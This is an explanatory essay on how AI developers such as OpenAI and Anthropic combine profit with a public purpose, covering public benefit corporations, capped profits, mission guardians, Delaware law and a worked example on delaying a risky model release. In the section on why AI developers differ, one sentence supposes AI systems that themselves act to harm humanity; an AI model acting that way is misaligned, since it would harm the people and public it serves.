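# Social enterprise structures for AI developers: combining profit with a public purpose

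## What a social enterprise is and why AI developers consider becoming one

A social enterprise is an organisation that earns its income by trading and has a binding social purpose that is at least as important as profit. It falls between a charity, which has a public purpose and no owners to pay, and an ordinary company, which exists to make money for its owners. The term covers several legal forms, and no single law defines it. Some companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted versions of the idea, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

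IDEES, a French temporary-work agency, is an example from outside AI. It earns money by supplying staff to businesses, and its purpose is to help people who have trouble finding work into employment. Julie Battilana, Anne-Claire Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay, who discuss IDEES in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, call such organisations "hybrids" because they pursue social and commercial goals at once. "Hybrid" is a slightly broader term than "social enterprise", because it also covers companies whose owners are free to abandon the social goal.

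This difference is easy to miss among AI developers because their mission statements are so similar. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three of them. Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", and OpenAI and Anthropic state much the same aim. But Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company, while Anthropic's mission is written into its charter, the founding document that sets out a company's purpose and its owners' rights. When the mission costs money, the important questions are whether anyone has to follow it and whether anyone can enforce it.

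### Shares, boards and duties

A company divides its ownership into shares. Each share normally gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, the small group that appoints and dismisses the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions.

A company can separate voting rights from the claim on profit by issuing several classes of shares, some with many votes, some with none, and some with votes but no claim on profit. Patagonia, the American clothing company, announced in 2022 that it was transferring all its voting stock to a trust and all its nonvoting stock to a nonprofit. Anthropic has five classes, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that it put only one of them up for sale. He likens the arrangement to those of Zuckerberg,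 Musk and the New York Times, though these do not all serve the same purpose. Kelly (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?*, admires the newspaper's share structure as a way to protect a mission while outsiders trade the stock, whereas Zuckerberg's extra votes at Meta protect his own position. Share classes keep control away from ordinary investors, and whether this serves a public purpose depends on who holds the votes instead.

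Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the people or purpose they serve. In an ordinary company, this duty is usually interpreted as shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run the company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) treat shareholder primacy as a norm of American company law, at least in some states and above all in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated. They say that under this norm, profit takes priority over safety when the two conflict.

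The norm is looser in practice. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on proper information. A board that delays a risky product can nearly always argue that the delay is good for the company in the long run, so the law seldom forces directors to choose the profitable option. Much of the pressure to do so comes from shareholders who can vote the board out, from executives' pay in shares, and from what people in business expect of each other.

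A nonprofit works under a different rule, the non-distribution constraint. It may make a surplus but must put the money back into its purpose instead of paying it out to owners. (A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose the law recognises as a public benefit.) A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board typically chooses its own successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider this a strength but also a weakness, because nobody outside the board can vote it out if it becomes lazy or misguided.

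All these arrangements are vulnerable to mission drift, the gradual replacement of an organisation's stated purpose by commercial aims. Drift can happen without bad faith, because an organisation must stay solvent to operate. As Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay point out, board members may come to spend more time and resources on revenue than on the mission. An agency like IDEES would drift if it filled its books with applicants who would have found jobs anyway. Drift of this kind is hard to catch with a rule against bad decisions, because each placement would look like ordinary good business and the agency might never decide to abandon its purpose.

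### Four questions that separate the forms

Social enterprise structures differ in what goals directors must pursue, what investors may take out, who chooses the board, and who can enforce the purpose. The table shows the usual arrangement for five forms, though companies often depart from it by adding terms to their charters.

| Form | What must directors aim at? | What may investors take out? | Who chooses the board? | Who can enforce the purpose? |
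|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders' financial benefit, with wide discretion | Whatever profit the board distributes | Shareholders | No public purpose to enforce; shareholders can sue over their own interests |
| Charity | Its charitable purpose | Nothing | Usually the board itself | A public authority, such as a US state's attorney general |
| UK community interest company | Benefit to a community | Dividends up to a cap; an asset lock protects the rest | Its members (shareholders, where it has shares) | A dedicated public regulator |
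| Public benefit corporation | A balance of shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a named public benefit | Whatever profit the board distributes | Shareholders | In Delaware, shareholders |
| Foundation-owned company | Usually the same as in an ordinary company, under an owner with a fixed purpose | Ordinary dividends; the foundation's part goes to its purpose | The foundation, whose own board usually picks its successors | The foundation; in some countries a public supervisor as well |

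The most important form for AI is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. A PBC does not need B Corp certification, a private label that the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies it has assessed. People often confuse the two, which is understandable because B Lab, as Kelly recounts, also designed the original model for the legal form.

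As the PBC's row shows, a PBC differs from an ordinary company only in its directors' aim and in having a purpose to enforce. Investors can take out just as much money, and they still choose the board. Kelly thinks the change from maximising profits to making them is a large one. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think it does little by itself, because a company can profess a public benefit as a pretext and the duty to consider that benefit will hardly slow the company down. Courts already leave directors so much discretion that a broader duty alone probably wouldn't change many decisions, unless the people exercising that discretion also changed.

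Other structures therefore add limits on money or on control. A capped-profit structure limits investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment. OpenAI had such a cap from 2019 until its restructuring in October 2025, and its investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, according to NBC News' *A nonprofit on top, billions below*. An asset lock reserves a company's assets for its purpose and bars their transfer to private owners. The UK built one into the community interest company, a legal form it designed for social enterprises, so that owners cannot sell the business and keep the proceeds.

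Limits on investors' control work through a mission guardian, a person or body that investors don't choose and that has the power to put the purpose ahead of their wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs that also have a mission guardian. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. It held 26% of the shares in OpenAI's business when the restructuring closed, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it has the right to appoint every director and replace them at any time. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. The trust's special shares carry no claim on profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, those shares have the power to elect a majority of the board.

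The foundation-owned company is an older structure related to both. Its controlling owner is a foundation whose purpose is fixed in its charter. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that such companies are popular in parts of Europe, especially Denmark, and rare in the United States, where tax rules discourage them.

Companies give enforcement the least attention in their announcements. If no outsider can enforce a company's purpose, that purpose depends on the people in charge continuing to care about it. A public official can enforce a charity's purpose, and this mattered when OpenAI planned to restructure. Former employees and other charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2025). In a Delaware PBC that no charity controls, only shareholders can enforce the public benefit, and they have the most to gain if the company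 neglects it.

### Why AI developers in particular

Most industries that do harm get by with ordinary companies and regulation. The case for treating AI differently starts with harm to people outside a transaction. Economists call the cost of such harm an externality, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that AI produces externalities at every scale. Small-scale examples include a chatbot giving a user bad health advice or defaming a stranger. Larger ones include propaganda, surveillance and job losses. The most extreme are weapons of mass destruction that someone develops with an AI system's help, and AI systems that themselves act to harm humanity.

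A user who gets bad advice from an AI system can take their money elsewhere. A stranger harmed by the system may never have been a customer, and most victims of a weapon made with its help would be neither customers nor shareholders of the developer, so their losses would not show up in its sales. A court might award damages afterwards, but no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale AI developers themselves describe. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a weak deterrent against the most serious harms.

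Regulation is the usual answer to externalities, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein give several reasons to expect problems with regulating AI. Regulators know less about the technology than developers do, and may end up deferring to them. Research can move to another country. Governments may want AI's military uses enough to join the race to develop it. These problems are a reason one might want a second safeguard inside the company, though they don't show that a company's own structure would do better than regulation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein favour using both together.

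A charity would be the natural choice if outsiders' safety were the only concern, and OpenAI began as one in 2015. It hoped to raise its capital from donations, but they fell short. A nonprofit can accept gifts and borrow, but it cannot sell shares, because investors buy shares for the profit they might receive and the non-distribution constraint forbids a nonprofit from giving them any. For the same reason, it cannot pay researchers in shares, while its competitors can.

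When OpenAI opened a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it predicted that it would need "on the order of $10 billion", according to NBC News. That now looks modest next to the $81.3 billion raised by the sale of shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026, a figure reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share counts for Anthropic and its founders in Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* suggest that nearly all of the money went to the company.

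Much of the need is for computing power. In the week of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an OpenAI Forum audience that access to computing power and its supporting infrastructure was the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI. He said the new structure would remove that bottleneck.

A developer that worries about how its work affects outsiders may still want to build the most advanced systems. It then has a reason to consider a structure between a charity and an ordinary company, because it wants investors' money without their control. But investors can refuse those terms or ask for better ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in 2025 that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company". Lévesque thinks the leading AI companies all favour financial interest over public purpose in the end, whatever their structure.

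### Which developer has which form

Lists of this kind go out of date quickly, as the case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows. It began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Fortune still listed xAI as a benefit corporation a year later, and so did the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in July 2025. TipRanks reported that when xAI merged with Musk's social network X, the combined company did not resume the status. It then merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026.

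As of early December 2026 the position is this:

- OpenAI is a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) confirmed on 4 December.
- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq since 19 November, in which a trust has the power to elect most of the board.
- xAI, which took the name SpaceXAI in July according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, is part of SpaceX, where Musk holds voting control, as the news report *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) notes.
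- Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which Lévesque classes as a traditional for-profit corporation.
- Meta is an ordinary listed company, as the Future of Life Institute recorded in 2025.

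## The case for combining profit and purpose, and the case against

Economists have a well-known argument, first developed to explain nonprofits, for why a business might gain from binding itself to a purpose other than profit.

### Why a seller might give up profit

Henry Hansmann, an American legal scholar, set out the argument in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Markets serve buyers well when buyers can compare products, agree on clear terms and check that they got what they paid for. Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for cases where they can't. One of his examples was nursing care, where a patient may be too frail to judge the care or complain about it, and an insurer often pays the bill. A home that belongs to investors could spend less on care, keep the savings and lose few customers. A nonprofit home has less reason to do this, because the non-distribution constraint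 stops it from paying the savings out to owners. Buyers who know this have a reason to trust it. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits might run less efficiently without a profit motive, and thought the extra trust made up for this only where buyers were badly placed to judge.

This account applies only partly to AI. A programmer can test whether code from Claude runs, but customers can't easily see how a developer trained its model or which safety tests it skipped. However, the theory is about protecting buyers, and the largest harms from AI would fall on people who never bought anything. The protection it describes also depends on the ban on paying out profits, which doesn't apply to OpenAI's business or to Anthropic. On Hansmann's reasoning, customers have little more reason to trust these two companies than any other, unless the mission guardians protect them as the ban does in a nonprofit.

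The theory also has trouble outside AI. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the German car-parts maker Mahle, although buyers can judge beer and car parts well. They doubt that contract failure is the full explanation even for hospitals. Only 1,219 of 6,120 US hospitals are for-profit, but Hwang and Lund suspect that patients care much more about distance, doctors and insurance than about legal form.

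Hwang and Lund's own theory starts instead from agency costs, the losses that result when managers who run a business with other people's money slack off or enrich themselves. In an ordinary company, shareholders watch the managers because their own money is at risk. Many nonprofits do well even though they have no shareholders to guard against waste, and Hwang and Lund think a purpose can substitute for shareholders. Managers can use it to settle conflicts between goals, people who believe in it work harder and sometimes accept lower pay, and staff who joined because of it will object when managers stray. A pure nonprofit also keeps the money that shareholders would otherwise take out.

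Hwang and Lund don't claim that combining profit and purpose works everywhere. The purpose has to be authentic, which depends on how much of its profits the company visibly spends on it. The pure nonprofit form best suits a business with thin margins and modest capital needs, such as a school. A mixed form, in which investors put in money but have little control, suits a business that needs a lot of capital, earns high margins and spends heavily on research. They expect such a business to last longest where it faces strong competition for customers and staff.

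AI developers need capital, spend heavily on research and compete hard for both customers and staff. Their margins are less certain, because every answer a model gives uses computing power, so costs rise with sales more than they do for ordinary software. Hwang and Lund include competition as a condition because it punishes lazy managers, but it also punishes a company that gives up revenue to protect strangers. Competition could therefore keep an AI developer efficient while weakening its commitment to its purpose.

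Authenticity is the most doubtful condition. Hwang and Lund warn that paying managers for share performance can undermine the motivation a purpose creates, and AI developers pay their people partly in shares. More basically, the theory explains why some companies with a purpose succeed as businesses, so an AI developer could meet every condition and prosper without making anyone outside the company safer.

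### The promised gains

The best evidence for combining profit and purpose concerns recruitment and motivation. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 500,000 people in 429 firms. Hwang and Lund cite its finding that a clear and authentic purpose improved financial results, but success may also make staff think well of their employer, and comparing firms makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Field experiments can separate them better. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Daniel Hedblom and colleagues, 2019) found that workers produced more, at a lower wage cost, when their employer convinced them that their work made the world better.

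None of this research is about AI developers. It also measures what workers believe, which a company can influence without changing its legal form. The evidence for AI is mostly anecdotal. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that he turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join it, when OpenAI was a charity with no shares to give. People who join now get both a mission and potentially very valuable shares, so it is hard to know which attracted them.

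The claim that a public purpose wins customers' trust remains unproven. Hwang and Lund suggest that buyers get a "warm glow" from a company with a purpose and may pay more for its products, but their examples are companies that sell eggs, shoes and glasses, not AI. Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), count lighter regulatory scrutiny among the benefits of nonprofit status for a company, but they consider it a danger to the public. If a regulator trusts a company because of its structure and scrutinizes it less, and the structure then fails, the public is worse off than if the company had never adopted it.

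A third promised benefit is more patient decision-making. Investors who can't replace the board can't punish it for a bad quarter or sell the company without its consent. According to Hwang and Lund, nonprofit managers name this as a main benefit, but they would have reason to say so even if it weren't true, because the same protection keeps bad managers in their jobs. Hwang and Lund think this protection mainly helps businesses with long and costly research, such as drug companies.

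The benefit that matters most to outsiders is the freedom to refuse something profitable but harmful. Hwang and Lund give the example of Patagonia, which expanded its repair and second-hand programmes knowing they would reduce sales of new clothes. They contrast it with Amazon, which in 2018 rejected a request from 450 employees to stop selling facial recognition software to the police. These cases illustrate this freedom, but two chosen examples can't show how often a structure produces it. Patagonia also has no outside investors to object, and the freedom matters only if directors want to use it.

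### Whether directors would use the freedom

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, argue against stakeholderism, the view that directors should serve everyone a company affects as well as its shareholders. They think directors generally would not give up profit to protect others, mainly because they have little incentive to do so. Investors appoint the directors, and directors' pay often rises with the share price. Directors who sacrifice profit lose money and perhaps their seats, and the people they protect can't reward them. Bebchuk and Tallarita also investigated whether corporate leaders had used their discretion to protect stakeholders in the past. They concluded that stakeholderism was "inadequate" and "substantially counterproductive". It can do harm because directors who may serve many interests can defend almost any decision as serving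 one of them. Shareholders then find it harder to hold directors to account, and nobody else gains the power to do so.

This objection applies fully to a PBC with no mission guardian, but less directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which each have one. Tallarita considered companies with such a guardian in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Board Agenda reported his argument that a company serious about its social purpose must restrain its executives as well as its investors. He didn't think independent directors were enough, because a director who gains nothing from profit may also have no particular incentive to pursue the social goal. He suggested outside scrutiny of the board's decisions and rewards tied to the social goal.

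Tallarita also wanted directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology, and he thought the board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts. But he knew of no design that reliably withstands the profit motive, and he concluded that only governments could handle catastrophic risks.

Hwang and Lund partly answer this objection by saying that a specific purpose narrows directors' discretion, and that a company can give the people it affects a role in governing it. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that works in shipping, for example, belongs to a foundation whose board answers to a council of 45. Employees hold seven seats, and organisations such as the shipowners' and marine insurers' associations fill another 19. This works because shipowners and insurers already have associations that can send representatives, but the possible victims of a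 weapon built with an AI system's help have no such associations.

### Pressure from people who don't need a vote

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a listed company can lose its social commitments even when most of its shareholders support them. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for the company, planning to raise profits by polluting more. Each shareholder may dislike the plan but knows that their few shares won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors who want to keep control expect such a bid and pollute more before it comes. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift".

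*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that both companies guarded against shareholders when the larger threat came from staff and suppliers who also own a stake. It calls them "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any investor does and the company can't operate without them. Employees usually have reason to fear a single-minded pursuit of profit, which can mean lower wages or layoffs, but skilled AI developers have little to fear because rivals will hire them at once. Their shares can also gain value quickly. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

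Investors, like staff, can put pressure on a company. They fund young companies in stages, so a company that has spent one round of funding needs their goodwill for the next. Gad Weiss notes that investors could use this dependence to make a company give safety a lower priority (*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, 2025, cited in Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). Many venture capitalists also favor risk, because they count on one or two huge successes to pay for many failures.

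A cloud supplier has a different kind of leverage. Observers believe that much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI took the form of credit for computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". Founders also have leverage if investors and staff would leave with them. Investors, suppliers, founders and employees can all apply pressure by withholding money, servers or work, even if their votes are taken away.

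Hwang and Lund disagree most directly with *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* over why nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back. Hwang and Lund treat the threat as a success for their theory, because they think committed staff corrected a board that was putting the mission at risk. *Amoral Drift* treats it as staff protecting their shares. The episode can't really settle this, because the company's survival served both motives. A case in which employees gave up a lot of money for the mission would be much better evidence for Hwang and Lund.

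The chapter discusses some remedies. A company could give staff more shares if it meets safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety. Staff would also probably receive those shares after about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. The company could also borrow money on terms that turn the debt into shares if it abandons its mission, which would dilute the stakes of everyone who had pushed for that. But it would need to find lenders who care enough about the mission to accept low interest.

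The chapter appeared in March 2025, when both companies were private. Anthropic has since gone public, so small investors who care about its mission can now buy its shares. But it also has the scattered shareholders whom Hart and Zingales worried about, although a bidder would have to deal with the trust's power over the board.

Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, argue that the mixed form itself suffers from "dual incoherence": the nonprofit part lacks the openness and independence of a proper charity, and the business part escapes the takeovers and clear duties to investors that discipline an ordinary company. Directors who represent the public have formal authority but no money, staff or shareholders behind them, so their control becomes symbolic. The public may still believe that somebody is in charge of safety. They add that reform gets harder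 as the company grows, because more people depend on the existing arrangement.

Some of this goes too far. A state official can still enforce the purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit, so the charity's discipline hasn't disappeared. Their main evidence also comes from one crisis at one company, and a nonprofit board that lost one confrontation may still have influenced many quieter decisions. They prefer the model of Apertus, an open language model that Swiss public institutions built as public infrastructure, but they concede that nonprofits struggle to raise capital, as OpenAI did. I think their warning about symbolic control is the hardest part of their case to answer, because outsiders can't easily tell a guardian that never needs to intervene from one that is afraid to.

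### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company has a new AI model ready. Delaying it for more tests would cost shareholders 10 units of money and spare outsiders an expected harm worth 30 units.

A board that considers only shareholders' returns releases the model unless it expects more than a third of the harm to come back to the company through lawsuits or lost customers, because a third of 30 is 10. A balancing board that gives outsiders' losses the same weight as shareholders' losses delays the release, because 30 is more than 10. But a duty to balance doesn't specify how much weight outsiders should get. If the board counts their harm at a fifth of its size, the 30 shrinks to 6, and the board releases the model while still meeting its duty to balance.

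Suppose a rival releases a similar model anyway. If the danger is that someone will use such a model to build a weapon, they can use the rival's, so the delay prevents no harm to outsiders. Fried and Reiter make this point about mission guardians in general: companies without guardians will rush to take the profitable opportunities that a guarded company gives up. They also think that guardians may do too much. But if the danger is a fault found only in the company's own model, the rival's release doesn't reproduce it, and a delay still prevents the full 30 of harm. Between these extremes, a board that weighs shareholders and outsiders equally should delay as long as doing so still prevents more than 10 of harm, assuming the rival's release hasn't also raised the cost to shareholders.

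The rival may reason the same way. Two balancing boards could each release a dangerous model because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Finally, suppose there is no rival, but investors will fund the next round only if the company releases the model, and the round is worth 100 to shareholders.

| Situation | Cost of delay to shareholders | Harm that delay prevents | Board that counts only shareholders | Board that counts both equally |
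|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, funding secure | 10 | 30 | Releases | Delays |
| Rival's model can do the same harm | At least 10 | 0 | Releases | Releases |
| Harm comes from a fault in the company's own model, and a rival releases | At least 10 | 30 | Releases | Delays, if the cost stays below 30 |
| Funding depends on release | 110 | 30 | Releases | Releases |

With funding at stake, the board would choose to delay only if it counted outsiders' losses nearly four times as heavily as shareholders'. A mission guardian could still insist on delay, because it is allowed to put the purpose first. But others could argue that a company without money can't pursue its mission, and that less careful developers would take its place. A guardian that accepts this argument may release the model in good faith.

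The better choice depends largely on whether the threat is real. If the board thinks the chance of losing the round is only one in ten, the expected loss from delay is 20 and delay is still better. At one in five, the two options are equally good. The directors will probably get their estimate from executives who own shares and talk to the investors, so those executives have considerable influence over a decision that is formally the board's.

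Tallarita also suggested making safety profitable. If customers would pay at least 10 extra for a model that had passed more tests, shareholders would lose nothing by waiting, so even a board that cared only about shareholders would have no reason to rush. A law that fined every developer more than it could earn from an early release would have a similar effect. It would also bind the rival, and investors would gain nothing by demanding an early release.

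## The duty to balance profit and purpose in a public benefit corporation

Under Delaware law, the board in the last example could count harm to outsiders at a fifth of its actual size and still meet its duty to balance. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. The state created the PBC on 1 August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. The rules specific to PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Otherwise, a PBC follows the same company law as any other Delaware corporation.

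### What the statute requires

A company becomes a PBC by stating in its charter that it is one and naming at least one specific public benefit. Under section 362, a public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on some category of people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. This covers almost any good cause, including clean oceans and chamber music. No official has to approve the choice or decide whether the benefit is large enough to matter.

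Section 365 requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. For an AI developer, the people affected would include its staff and users and, on a natural reading, strangers attacked by someone using its model.

A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet, because a challenger has to show that no sensible person would have approved. Suppose a developer's staff recommend eight weeks of safety tests and the board allows two, to keep up with a rival. The directors have read the staff's memo, and none of them has a private deal that depends on the release date. Some sensible people would probably approve, so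 the directors have done their duty. They would also have done it by allowing all eight weeks and losing sales. They would lose this protection if they had never looked at the test results, or if they stood to gain privately from an early release.

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020), which the governor signed on 16 July 2020, further protected directors. Since then, owning the company's shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing profit and purpose, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. A director whose wealth is nearly all in the company's stock can therefore vote for the early release and still count as disinterested.

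Under the same amendments, directors' failure to balance profit and purpose doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty if they had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides that it does. This matters because Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Before 2020, a PBC had this protection only if its charter included it. The Delaware Code shows no later change to the section, so this is still the law.

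Directors do not owe a duty to people outside the company just because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit.

The reporting rules are also light. At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's performance. Because the board both chooses the standards and assesses the company against them, a developer could measure itself by the number of safety papers it published, report a good year, and leave out a serious accident that no objective covered.

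Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) contrasts Delaware law with the law in many other states, where benefit corporations must publish a report every year and have a third party evaluate them. In Delaware, both are optional. A company can commit to more, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it agreed with California's attorney general to publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

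### Adopting the status and dropping it

Until 2020, an ordinary company needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a PBC, and a PBC needed the same to become an ordinary company again. Amendments that year cut the threshold to a simple majority of outstanding shares in both directions (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Outstanding shares are all those held by shareholders, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If a company has 100 million outstanding shares and 70 million are voted, approval now takes about 71% of the votes cast, down from about 95% under the old rule.

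Delaware also stopped letting shareholders who opposed a conversion demand that the company buy them out at a value set by a court. JD Supra reports that the possible cash cost of these buyouts appears to have deterred some companies from converting. Veeva Systems, a software company listed since 2013, became a PBC in 2021.

The 2020 changes made the form easier to adopt and, to the same degree, easier to leave. The statute does not require a company that has raised money, hired staff or won customers because of its purpose to keep that purpose. Shareholders with a bare majority of the shares can end it, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

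What is left of section 363 still prevents a nonprofit corporation without shareholders from merging with a PBC. This closes one route by which a charity's assets could pass to investors, and it is relevant to OpenAI, whose PBC has such a nonprofit above it.

### What directors may now refuse

PBC directors who give up profit don't have to present the decision as good for the company in the long run, as directors of an ordinary corporation do. They can record in the minutes that a delay will cost shareholders money and that they chose it to protect other people. This candour has some practical value. If a survey shows that customers don't care about extra testing, a board that justified it as good for the brand loses its stated reason, while a board that justified it as preventing harm does not.

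The legal difference between a public benefit corporation and a conventional one is probably largest when somebody tries to buy the company. Delaware's Supreme Court established the Revlon rule in a 1986 case about Pantry Pride's bid for the cosmetics company Revlon. Under this rule, directors of a conventional corporation must in certain conditions, broadly once they have decided to sell control, get shareholders the best price available. They can't accept a lower offer because they think that bidder would treat users better.

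Jens Dammann, who teaches company law at the University of Texas, told Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* that he was "fairly confident" that PBCs are exempt from the rule requiring directors to seek the best price for shareholders when selling a company. Michael Dorff of UCLA noted in the same article that nobody has litigated the question. The wording of the statute supports Dammann, since it would be odd to require directors to balance three interests in everyday decisions but consider only one when selling the company. Still, a board that turned down a very high bid would be relying on an argument no court has yet accepted.

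In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis discusses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. He argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, they would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's value. A public benefit charter is meant to keep directors from being forced to accept such an offer.

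If Twitter had been a PBC with a purpose such as fair public debate, its directors could have weighed Musk's plans for the site against the price he offered. They could also have sold to him with the same legal protection, since the price benefited shareholders, whose interests are among the three that directors must balance. The PBC form lets a board refuse a bid, which helps only if the board wants to refuse. Even then, the bidder can ask the shareholders to elect directors who will sell.

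### What the duty leaves open

Delaware law gives no weights for the three interests and sets no minimum for the public benefit, so a PBC that spent a thousandth of its revenue on its purpose would break no numerical rule. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, makes the general point that a company's legal form "confers discretion without directing its exercise".

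Leaving the duty loose has some merit because it lets directors who care about the purpose respond to events. Nobody drafting a charter in 2021 could have known which risks a model would pose in 2026, and a fixed weight for outsiders' interests might have produced absurd results. But directors who don't care about the purpose have the same freedom, and an outsider reading the board's decisions may not be able to tell which kind of director made them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Until then, directors who balance profit and purpose will often make the same decisions as directors who maximise profit.

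Shareholders also still elect the board, unless the company's share structure provides otherwise, as it does at OpenAI Group and Anthropic. At Anthropic, the trust has power over board seats, and the founders collectively hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes this for leaving public shareholders with "zero voice". That is slightly exaggerated, because they can vote, but they can't outvote the founders on those matters.

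The same column counts 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's 318-page preliminary prospectus and notes a warning that the company "cannot assure" investors it will achieve that purpose. Such warnings are normal in a prospectus, but this one also fairly describes the legal position, because the duty covers how directors make decisions and doesn't guarantee the results.

### What the purpose clauses would forbid

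Directors of a public benefit corporation must take the purpose in its charter into account. This gives the purpose some legal force, unlike the motto "Don't Be Evil", which Google featured in its prospectus when it went public in 2004. How much the purpose rules out depends on its wording.

Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). The later versions he had seen, the last from 2024, commit it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The new wording gives directors a better reason to give up revenue now for safety later. It could also help them defend a present harm by pointing to a large future benefit.

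Only the word "responsibly" in Anthropic's public benefit clause limits how the company works. It would plausibly forbid releasing a model with no safeguards after the company's own tests showed the model could help someone build a biological weapon. It is much less clear that it would forbid releasing the same model with imperfect safeguards because a rival was about to release something similar. The clause also treats developing advanced AI as part of the benefit, so a board that wanted to stop development altogether would have to make the possible but awkward argument that stopping was a way of developing responsibly.

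The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI Group's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's. The nonprofit's purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people can do. This clause names an outcome and doesn't require OpenAI to build anything. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the company's restructuring, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". A board that decided to stop development would therefore have an easier time under OpenAI's clause than under Anthropic's.

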